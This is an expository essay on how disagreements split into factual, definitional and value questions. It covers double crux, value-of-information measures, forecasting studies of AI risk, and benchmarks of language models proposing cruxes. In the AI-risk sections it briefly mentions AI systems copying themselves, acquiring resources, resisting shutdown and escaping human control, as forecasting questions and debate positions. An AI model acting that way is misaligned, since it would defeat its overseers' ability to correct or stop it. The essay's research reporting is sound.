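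Putnam argues that facts and values cannot be separated by defining "cruel" as "causes deep suffering" plus an expression of disapproval. He points out that surgeons caused great pain before anaesthesia but were not normally being cruel, while someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. He adds that "deep suffering" already contains a judgement, because it does not simply mean a lot of pain. In his view, people can use "cruel" skilfully only if they can see, at least in imagination, what is bad about cruelty.

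This is less of a problem for Chalmers's test than it might seem, because the test doesn't require translating the banned word. Parents who disagree about whether the teacher is cruel can drop the word and ask whether he read a pupil's private letter aloud to the class. But they cannot first compile a complete and neutral list of the facts about his cruelty and leave the values for later, because they need some idea of what cruelty is to know which facts belong on the list.

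Some of the hospital's terms are easier than others to separate into a fact and a value judgement. "Safe" divides fairly easily into how many patients come to harm and whether that number is acceptable. "Abandoned", which the patients' representative might say of someone sent home unseen, is harder to divide this way. "Missed" involves a value judgement even though it looks factual, because whether advice to get seen the same day counts as a miss depends on how long a patient can reasonably be left waiting.

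Putnam also argues that science relies on values, since scientists prefer theories that are coherent, simple and plausible. He says that these values serve the aim of describing the world correctly, which is a different concern from justice or compassion. Relying on them therefore does not turn the nurse's prediction into a question of moral value.

Putnam keeps a modest distinction between facts and values, despite the title of his book. *The Last Collapse?* (2022), a review of the book, describes his target as an inflated dichotomy in which every statement must be either descriptive or evaluative. He compares the modest distinction to the one between chemical judgements and judgements outside chemistry. It is useful in some contexts but doesn't have to apply everywhere.

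Sorting claims into facts, definitions and values may require only a distinction that works for the claims at hand. The people at the hospital don't need a theory of value to see that a trial can count deaths but not determine how many are acceptable.

### When a factual dispute stands in for another one

Even a clearly factual question may not be what divides people. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that each side in an environmental dispute can usually find legitimate science that suits its values. Different disciplines also study different things, so a plant geneticist and an ecologist may both do good work on genetically modified crops and give the two sides different facts to cite. More research can then prolong the argument.

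Sarewitz concluded that people must bring the underlying value dispute into the open and settle it politically before science can help much. His conclusion is close to the outcome claim, but he based it on cases such as climate change and nuclear waste and did not test it. At the hospital, the patients' representative might criticise the size of the trial, then the choice of patients, then the length of the follow-up. Each criticism could be sound, and the representative might still oppose the tool even if the management answered them all.

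Values can also affect how people read the evidence. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is by far the largest number.

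Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had fallen or risen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer favoured gun control in one version and counted against it in the other.

Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, people were more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the data supported their side than when it did not. Among less numerate participants, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers to protect the views of their group.

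The claim that skill makes the bias worse has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023) contradicts it. That does not rule out the bias itself, but people in any group may also check surprising results more carefully.

These experiments suggest that evidence can work badly as a remedy even when a sorter has correctly labelled a question as factual, though they do not show that the effect of a handgun ban is a question of value. They also suggest a way to help, since the same table caused less trouble when it was about skin cream. The hospital could show the nurse and the management the trial results, ask them which group did better, and only then reveal which group had the tool.

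### When people argue about values as if they were facts

The opposite mistake is to treat a question of value as if it had a factual answer. *Using Stasis Theory as a Heuristic for Examining Epistemological Dilemmas* (Bowles, 2026) gives an example from the podcast *Armchair Expert*. Its host, Dax Shepard, had promoted a contest in which one man tried to reach 270 pounds by gaining muscle and another by losing weight. Some listeners called this fat shaming, and Shepard asked the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had written a book about shame, whether she could see their point.

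O'Neil answered that the show was shaming its audience by presenting weight as a choice. She said shaming is inappropriate if the target has no voice or no choice. Shepard replied that the contestant had chosen to take part and that he had told nobody to lose weight, so her first criterion "has not been met". Bowles thinks the conversation went wrong because a request for an opinion about values turned into an argument about facts. O'Neil was also talking about the audience, while Shepard answered about the contestant. In addition, the term "fat shaming" both describes and condemns. Bowles analyses a single conversation, which illustrates the mistake but can't show how often people make it.

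To help people avoid the mistake, Bowles proposes a scale from value to fact, with definition in the middle. A claim belongs at the fact end if perfect knowledge would settle it, even if nobody has that knowledge. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is close to the fact end. "Is it acceptable to lie about a small mistake to avoid an unfair punishment?" is close to the value end. "Does community policing reduce crime better than a larger police force?" is somewhere in between, because researchers must first agree on what counts as community policing.

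A second scale measures how well established a claim is among the people present. If everyone at the hospital already accepts that a missed heart attack is worse than an unnecessary test, they don't have to debate it just because it is a value judgment.

Bowles advises people to be less certain about claims near the value end. This is sensible if it makes them more willing to listen, but it is not a reason to stop arguing. Putnam holds that value judgements can be reasonable or unreasonable, and even Stevenson, who was more pessimistic, thought that discussion could change attitudes.

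### Which disputes resist sorting

A mixed dispute can be easy to sort. The union and the company, for example, can audit the accounts and bargain about the rest. Sorting is harder when the two sides cannot agree on words to describe the matter. The management might suggest replacing "abandoned" with "discharged without a medical examination", and the patients' representative might reply that the new phrase leaves out what was wrong. The problem in bedrock disputes is narrower. The parties can usually see that more facts will not settle whether an act is right, but they may be unable to tell whether they disagree about what is right or only mean different things by "right".

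Disputes are also hard to classify when the stated disagreement stands in for another one. Whether the tool misses more emergencies than nurses do is largely a factual question. But if the nurse who raises it is mainly worried that the hospital will cut nursing jobs, "factual" describes the claim and not the nurse's objection. Nobody can tell this from the wording, so someone has to ask. The nurse may have good reasons not to answer, or may not have separated the two worries.

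The two sides may also fight over how to label the dispute, much as Roman advocates fought over the stasis. Management has the data, so it would do better if everyone treated the tool as a question of fact, while the patients' representative would do better if everyone treated it as a question of values. Someone then has to decide who chooses the label.

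## How do you find a crux and measure how much turns on it?

One way to avoid a fight over the label is to ask each person what would change their mind. If management asks the nurse whether a good trial result would change their mind, and the nurse says no, then missed emergencies are not the nurse's crux, however often they come up in the argument. Double crux is the best-known procedure for asking both sides this question. Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed it in the 2010s.

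### The double crux procedure

Suppose two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, sets out five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. The two may hold opposite views, or one may be 60% sure of a claim and the other 90%.
2. Make it concrete. They define their terms, pick specific cases and talk about actions where they can, so "uniforms are good for children" might become "this school should require uniforms next year".
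3. Look for a double crux. They can each list what would change their mind and compare lists, or think aloud together. The supporter might say that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, which the opponent doubts.
4. Check it. Each imagines that the claim turned out to be true, and then false, and notices whether their conclusion really changes. If the supporter would still want uniforms either way, there must be another reason.
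5. Repeat. The new claim may need a crux of its own, and so on until they reach something they can look up or test.

The two people have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, for example, that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. They may still disagree about uniforms, but they now know which evidence to look for.

Those if-then statements contain a shared value judgement, that less bullying would justify making children wear uniforms. Someone who thinks children should choose their own clothes would reject the statements. Sabien reasons that if two people are moral, intelligent and capable of mature reasoning, they must hold different underlying beliefs, or they would already agree. Stevenson's football example is a problem for this reasoning, because John and his mother hold the same belief about the danger. A double crux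 can be a claim about values, but the procedure steers people towards claims they can test.

### What goes wrong in practice

Double crux relies on people knowing what would change their minds. Sabien thinks people have "a huge advantage" in knowing the structure of their own beliefs, and could save time by telling each other where to look. People who have taught or used the method describe several ways this can fail.

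*The Basic Double Crux pattern*, a guide by the person who says they have taught the method most at CFAR, gives a facilitator four steps for finding a double crux. In its deliberately silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea and Alex thinks more people should. The facilitator asks Barbra whether her reason is that tea causes cancer, and whether she would accept tea if it were harmless. The facilitator then asks Alex whether tea causes cancer, and whether Alex would change sides if it did. They have a double crux if Barbra answers yes to both questions and Alex answers no to the first and yes to the second.

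Real conversations seldom go that smoothly. The same instructor likes to set aside at least four hours, and spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and translating what one person says into the other's terms. In one practice session, a participant argued about whether advertising does more harm than good. The double crux they found was how bad those harms are, which met the definition but nearly repeated the original question.

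Another reader of the guide pointed out that a claim can be a crux without being the reason for a belief. Suppose a parent trusts the head teacher and so believes both that the school should have uniforms and that uniforms reduce bullying. Learning that uniforms don't reduce bullying might shake the parent's support for them, but the parent still wouldn't know where the mistake was.

Some people refuse to answer the hypothetical question. Asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism, they repeat that vaccines don't. The instructor replies that admitting that a claim would change your mind can sound like endorsing it, especially in public, and that people sometimes have a good reason to refuse. In one conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests, the other person kept avoiding the question of whether it would matter if the movement's strategy were mistaken. The two worked out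 that the person also valued the protests as an expression of pain, so the strategy alone was not a crux.

People can also look for a crux in their own beliefs when they should consult an outside source. One user compared a session to people with no medical knowledge arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, and searching what they already believe when they could open a book on surgery.

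The handbook calls double crux preliminary and says it "has yet to receive formal study". The instructor admits that most people find the full method frustrating because it doesn't seem to work very well, though many like a simpler version in which they look only for their own cruxes. The instructor also half agrees with people who think the benefit comes from habits such as curiosity and paraphrasing. An experiment would therefore need a comparison group that practised those habits without looking for cruxes.

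### Measuring a question in bits

A claim can be a crux for someone even if it would shift their view only slightly, so it helps to measure how much depends on it. Value of information does this for claims that will turn out true or false. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as the expected reduction in uncertainty:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is a person's current probability for the claim they ultimately care about, and q is the probability that the answer to the crux question is yes. After a yes, the person's probability for the main claim becomes p₁, and after a no it becomes p₀. H measures uncertainty in bits:

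H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero when the person is certain either way. If the person's beliefs are consistent, p equals the average of p₁ and p₀, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose the management gives a probability of 0.7 that the triage tool will reduce deaths in its first year. It thinks a trial is equally likely to go well or badly, and would move to 0.9 after a good result and 0.5 after a bad one. H(0.7) is about 0.881 bits, H(0.9) is about 0.469 and H(0.5) is 1. On average, the trial would therefore remove 0.881 − 0.5 × 0.469 − 0.5 × 1, or about 0.147 bits of uncertainty, although a bad result would leave the management less sure than before. A perfect answer would remove all 0.881 bits, so the trial would provide about 17% of that reduction.

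A question scores well only if the person is unsure of the answer and learning it would change their belief. A question about an event that would transform their view scores poorly if they think the event is almost impossible. The measure can't be used on the view of the patients' representative that a sick person should not be turned away without being seen, because no later event will show whether that was true.

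### Why an informative question may not bring people closer

Now suppose the nurse thinks there is only a 0.2 probability that the tool will reduce deaths, and a 25% chance that the trial will go well. A good result would move the nurse to 0.5, and a bad one to 0.1. The nurse can expect to gain about 0.120 bits of information from the trial, and the gap between the nurse and the management will fall from 0.5 to 0.4 whether the result is good or bad.

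| | Before the trial | After a good result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Nurse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gap between management and nurse | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nurse's colleague | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gap between management and colleague | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The nurse's colleague also starts at 0.2 but, like the management, thinks the trial is equally likely to go either way. The trial is worth about 0.236 bits to the colleague, nearly twice as much as to the nurse. Yet the colleague stays just as far from the management, because both move by 0.2 in the same direction, whatever the result.

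The difference is that the nurse and the management also disagreed about how the trial would go, and the result settles that part of their dispute. If two people agree about how likely each answer is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average, however much each learns from it. This is a good reason to require a double crux to be a claim the two people disagree about.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses a separate measure called value of discrimination. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), define it as how much knowing the answer to a question is expected to change two people's beliefs relative to each other. They look at how far apart the two would be after a yes and after a no, and weight each distance by how likely the two think that answer is. The question is a convergent crux if the value is positive, meaning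 the two would disagree less than they do now, and a divergent crux if it is negative, meaning they would disagree more. The researchers measure disagreement with a logarithmic score for what each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right, rather than by subtracting one probability from the other as in the table.

In their example, Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. Both would put the chance at 90% if AI caused an economic transformation by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They differ because Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the transformation happens would remove almost all their disagreement, so that question scores 99.3% of the maximum.

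### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes on AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for real questions like this one in April and May 2023. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

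The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. Participants estimated how likely the answer to each question was to be yes, and how a yes would change their forecast of catastrophe.

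Their views barely moved. The median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, rather than to the arguments they had heard.

The two groups also had different cruxes. The table gives each group's median estimates for six of the questions, with value of information shown as a share of what a perfect answer would be worth to the participant.

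| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Value: concerned | Value: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
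| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction come within reach | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The first question would do the most to bring the two sides closer. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would worry them, and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one. Even so, the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

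For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether people it trusted would change their minds. This is a weak kind of crux, because if superforecasters became more worried, the sceptics would learn that something important had happened, but not what it was.

Some popular topics, including near-term economic growth and whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles, did not matter to the median participant on either side. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and gave a 15% chance of a yes to a question about severe cyberattacks using AI. A yes would leave Eve's estimate at 3%, so the question had no value as a crux for Eve.

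Rosenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the near-term questions accounted for so little of the disagreement. There may be better questions that nobody thought of, and events before 2030 may be weak evidence about 2100. The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limited how much they could expect to update, because someone who puts the probability at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

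Another explanation is that the two sides imagined different events when they read the same question. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless incident that met the question's wording. In that case, their factual disagreement was partly about definitions, and a yes in 2030 could start a new argument over what had happened.

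In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute also suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are an exception, since they are 39 points apart because they disagree about one question.

The groups were closer on the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a severe fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes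 slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived.

Labelling these forecasts as questions of fact and recommending more evidence would have been right in principle, but much of the evidence might not arrive for decades. Until then, the two sides disagree about how far to trust a long theoretical argument, and that disagreement is hard to turn into a forecasting question.

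Misunderstanding seems to explain only part of the result. Each side could summarise most of the other's main arguments. But one commenter on the Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The study had no group that spent eight weeks arguing in the ordinary way, so it can't show whether looking for cruxes helped. The nearest comparison is an earlier tournament on risks to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there, with incentives to share good arguments, also changed neither side's views much. Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about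 34% said the work had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures rely on the scientists' own recollections, and many of the scientists could run experiments on the point in dispute, which nobody can do for the year 2100.

A version of the AI-risk study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, but the researchers do not appear to have published an update on how the cruxes have turned out. Most have a deadline of 2030, and usually only a yes can be confirmed before then. One crux asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 10% and the sceptics 20%, but AI's recent results in mathematics probably mean the answer is already yes. Neither group expected a yes to change its forecast of catastrophe much. The median forecasts if the answer was yes were 20% for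 the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

### Asking experts for better questions

The Institute also tried interviewing experts one at a time. The main question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) was whether AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which plausible events would significantly change their estimate of that probability, and what further events would matter if those happened. The answers form a branching diagram, or conditional tree, in which each question assumes an answer to the one before.

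The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view. For comparison, they did the same with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two prediction platforms.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative. The highest-scoring question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.34% of the maximum. The highest-scoring platform question, about solving alignment for very capable AI, scored 0.28%.

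This suggests that people can find more informative questions if someone asks them to, but the questions they were compared with were easy to beat. Forecasters on those platforms often choose a question because its answer interests them, and nobody had selected the questions for how much their answers would reveal about extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, all of them were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they hurried many of their estimates.

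Like double crux, the scores in both of the Institute's studies depend on people correctly predicting how they would react to an answer. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to.

### Scoring models by what moves a market

CruxBench avoids that assumption by measuring how beliefs actually changed. Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. For each question, a language model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should have an answer within about a month. Another model later worked out the answer and when it became known. The researchers then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with the average in the 24 hours after.

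They could see how the price moved after the real answer, but not how it would have moved after the opposite one. So they scored each change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new belief is from an old one. Averaged over both possible answers, it equals the value of information. In the hospital example, the management's move from 0.7 to 0.9 would score 0.168 bits and its move to 0.5 would score 0.126, for an average of 0.147. One score is a poor measure of a single crux, but the average over hundreds of questions estimates how good a model is at proposing cruxes.

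| Source of the crux | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random moment in the period | 0.007 |
| Best moment, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than picking a moment at random, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for having tested eight models. The hindsight figure is a ceiling that no model could reach, because some price movements are noise or surprises. More capable models proposed better cruxes, and their scores correlated at 0.90 with a general index of ability. Because the tests used past events, the researchers could not fairly include newer models that might have learned the outcomes in training.

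The wording of a crux greatly affected its score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. When French authorities announced two arrests, the price rose from about 0.24 to 0.43. Five models had generated roughly the same question, whether the police would arrest or charge a suspect, which scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's model had generated a question about whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted to the arrests, and that question scored 0.002 bits.

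This also shows a weakness in the scoring, which rewards a question if its answer arrives when the price moves. In a market on whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, the price jumped when the members' return became public. A model that asked only whether they would make a public statement about their plans scored as highly as one that asked about formal talks on restarting the group. Other news could also have moved a price just as an answer arrived.

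As a further check, Dai and colleagues gave three other models a crux and its answer and asked them to forecast the main question. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average Brier score, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from GPT-5.4 helped much less, although its benchmark score was close to Opus's. The researchers noticed that many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes were about announcements and stated intentions, which can move a market even when they are weak evidence of what will happen.

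A market price also combines many people's beliefs into a single number. CruxBench can therefore reward questions that inform people, but it does not measure whether those questions bring two opponents closer to agreement.

### Can a model predict its own cruxes?

Double crux assumes that people can identify their own cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can say in advance what their cruxes will be. A model that answers the same question several times may reason differently each time, and the paper defines a crux as a sub-question on which those answers disagree and which might have changed the conclusion.

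Their main test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. A model predicted each game nine times from a fixed set of scouting reports. It also read all the reports for the game and listed the points it expected analysts to disagree on. The researchers then compared the nine predictions in pairs, extracted the factual questions they differed on, and grouped questions with the same meaning across the two lists.

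On average, only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists. As a baseline, the researchers kept the groups but shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from, which gave 39.2%. Interchangeable lists would have scored about the same as the baseline, so the lower score means that the two lists were about noticeably different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing.

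The same thing happened with 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the overlap was 39.9% against a baseline of 70.9%. The model that predicted the cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, which may explain part of the shortfall. That explanation doesn't apply to the basketball games, where asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the shortfall from 24.7 to 16.4 points.

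Extracting cruxes from one finished answer worked better than asking in advance. The overlap for basketball was 18.8%, against a baseline of 25.1%, and for Metaculus it was slightly above the baseline. But a single answer still missed many of the basketball cruxes that the researchers found by comparing all nine answers. Models were at most marginally better at predicting their own cruxes than another model's, so they showed little of the advantage that Sabien attributes to people.

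Low overlap does not prove that the predicted cruxes were worse. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive. One of the points on which its forecasts actually differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which anyone could look up. Someone trying to understand the game might learn more from looking at the free throws. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally and did not measure how much its answer would change the forecast. They also relied mostly on small models and used another model to decide which questions meant the same thing.

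Even so, their results suggest that comparing two AI systems' actual arguments is a better way to find the cruxes between them than asking either system what would change its mind. Jiang and colleagues compare arguments in this way in their method for scalable oversight. Someone would still need to change the answer to each crux and check whether either system's conclusion changes.

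## Can language models tell what kind of question divides people?

Comparing two sides' arguments can reveal a point they disagree on, but someone still has to work out what kind of point it is. A language model could do this in seconds for any number of disputes. People are not very consistent at this task, and knowing how well they do it helps in judging the model.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) sorts posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain a view and invite others to change it, into three types by their main claim. A claim of fact is about how the world is, such as "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers." A claim of value judges something good or bad, such as "The death penalty is morally unacceptable." A claim of policy is about what people should do, such as "Marijuana should be legalized."

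OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sorted the posts, and two members of the research team independently labelled 100 random posts as a check. Their agreement was 0.450 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they used the three labels about as often as the model did, they gave the same label to roughly 64 of the 100 posts. The sample is small and includes only one pair of people, but their agreement was no higher even though they worked on the project and had only three labels to choose from.

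GPT-5.1 agreed with one of the two human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.454), and better with the other (0.683). So a model can sort claims about as consistently as a person, although the two people did not agree closely. A second model, GLM-5.2, relabelled every post and agreed with GPT-5.1 at 0.751. The models may be better at the task than people, but they may also share biases from similar training.

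Labelling a claim is also easier than labelling a disagreement. All four objectors at the hospital could say "the hospital should not adopt this tool". A model could correctly label this a claim of policy and still miss what divides the objectors, which it can find only by looking at their reasons.

### Taking arguments apart

Koçak and colleagues did this in their podcast study, with a system that covered nearly 500 episodes. At most steps, a model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic work separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares their answers and makes the final decision. The steps are:

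1. Summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI on people and society, leaving out the host.
2. Extract each conclusion and the chain of premises that supports it, including premises that the guest left unstated but the argument needs.
3. Label each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value.
4. Pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, and ask whether one person could consistently hold both. If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
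5. In the remaining pairs, look for claims about the same thing that can't both be true, and give each of these clashes one of the five types.
6. Ask whether settling one clash would make another disappear. A clash that would disappear is derivative, and one that depends on no other is a root.

One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable, because developers can add safeguards as systems gradually improve. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, because doing so would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

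The system found seven clashes between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of which were root disagreements. They disagreed about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually (a forecast), whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones (a cause), and whether people's success in countering the dangers of earlier technologies is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance (a fact). The other four clashes followed from the disagreement over gradual progress. In one, LeCun compared AI safety to improving a jet engine, and Yampolskiy compared it to building a perpetual motion machine. Someone who heard only these analogies could argue about them for a long time without reaching the forecast they depend on.

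### What the podcast debates turned on

Guests state many facts that nobody disputes. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each type's share of the root disagreements with a base rate, its share of all the premises in the two arguments. In the debate over existential risk, 38.6% of the premises were factual. If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, 38.6% of the root disagreements would be factual, but only 19.0% were.

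The table shows the average share of root disagreements of each type, with the base rate in brackets.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current or past fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
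| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causes and forecasts are questions of fact in the older, broader sense, so the first three rows can be grouped together. They account for about 85% of the root disagreements over existential risk, 93% of those over jobs and 60% of those over companionship. Separating the three is still useful. Two people who disagree about whether AI will create as many jobs as it destroys already agree on most of the relevant history, so a report that repeats it would not help them much.

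Some disputes in the jobs debate also mix causal and value questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. The system traced their disagreement to two causal questions, whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. It also found two value questions, whether the change is desirable given the harm to social stability and whether it calls for urgent action even if people benefit on average.

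Values and definitions together made up 40% of the root disagreements over companionship, compared with about 30% of the premises. This would be expected if the two sides disagree about what a genuine relationship is. But that debate included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the difference could be due to chance. The results for existential risk rest on 193 conclusions, fewer than the 7,477 pairs the researchers analysed might suggest, because each conclusion appears in many pairs. The researchers allowed for this when they calculated the uncertainty.

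### How much of this did people check?

Two doctoral students checked the extraction of arguments by working through 30 of the summaries themselves and then looking at the system's version. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. By June 2026, after improvements to the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. The second check used the same 30 summaries, so it is a weaker test than a fresh sample would have been. The students compared the chains with model-written summaries, so they could not have noticed if a summary had dropped something the guest said.

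Their check did not cover the disagreements. For those, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another:

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models found the clash | 74.2% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| They gave it the same type, if both found it | 84.6% | 82.9% | 87.2% |

Multiplying the two rows suggests that both models found a clash and gave it the same type only about 60% of the time. GPT-4.1 decided the remaining cases. Nobody asked LeCun or Yampolskiy whether the three roots were what divided them. The researchers say they analysed expressed reasoning, which may differ from private reasoning.

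The choice of types matters too. The scheme has no type for disagreements about jurisdiction, although Koçak and colleagues describe their categories as covering every way opinions diverge. If the regulator's official said the hospital shouldn't decide alone, the system would probably record a value judgement about an action. The suggested remedy might then be negotiation, which wouldn't suit an official who thinks the decision belongs to someone else.

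The scheme has a similar problem with disputes over what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that predictions of AI catastrophe are untestable and therefore unscientific. The system compared this argument with one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a catastrophe, and gave one of the clashes a label outside the five types. The researchers changed the label to "value". They acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. The sceptics and worried researchers who looked for cruxes on AI risk had the second kind of disagreement, and calling it a clash of values would not have helped them.

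### When the scheme decides the answer

*TruthSplit* shows how much the choice of categories matters. The system compares how a claim looks from up to three of six political worldviews, such as libertarian, communist and religious-conservative. Its developers wrote a profile of each worldview, with its main values, principles and definitions of contested words. Given an argument for a universal basic income, for example, a model reasons from each profile to a position and then classifies how the positions differ.

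The system holds the argument's premises fixed and varies only the worldview, so it will tend to attribute disagreement to values and definitions even when the people who actually disagree doubt a premise. A disagreement over how a basic income would affect employment would presumably count as an "assumption gap". That category covers assumptions about both facts and values, so nobody could tell from the label whether to look for evidence.

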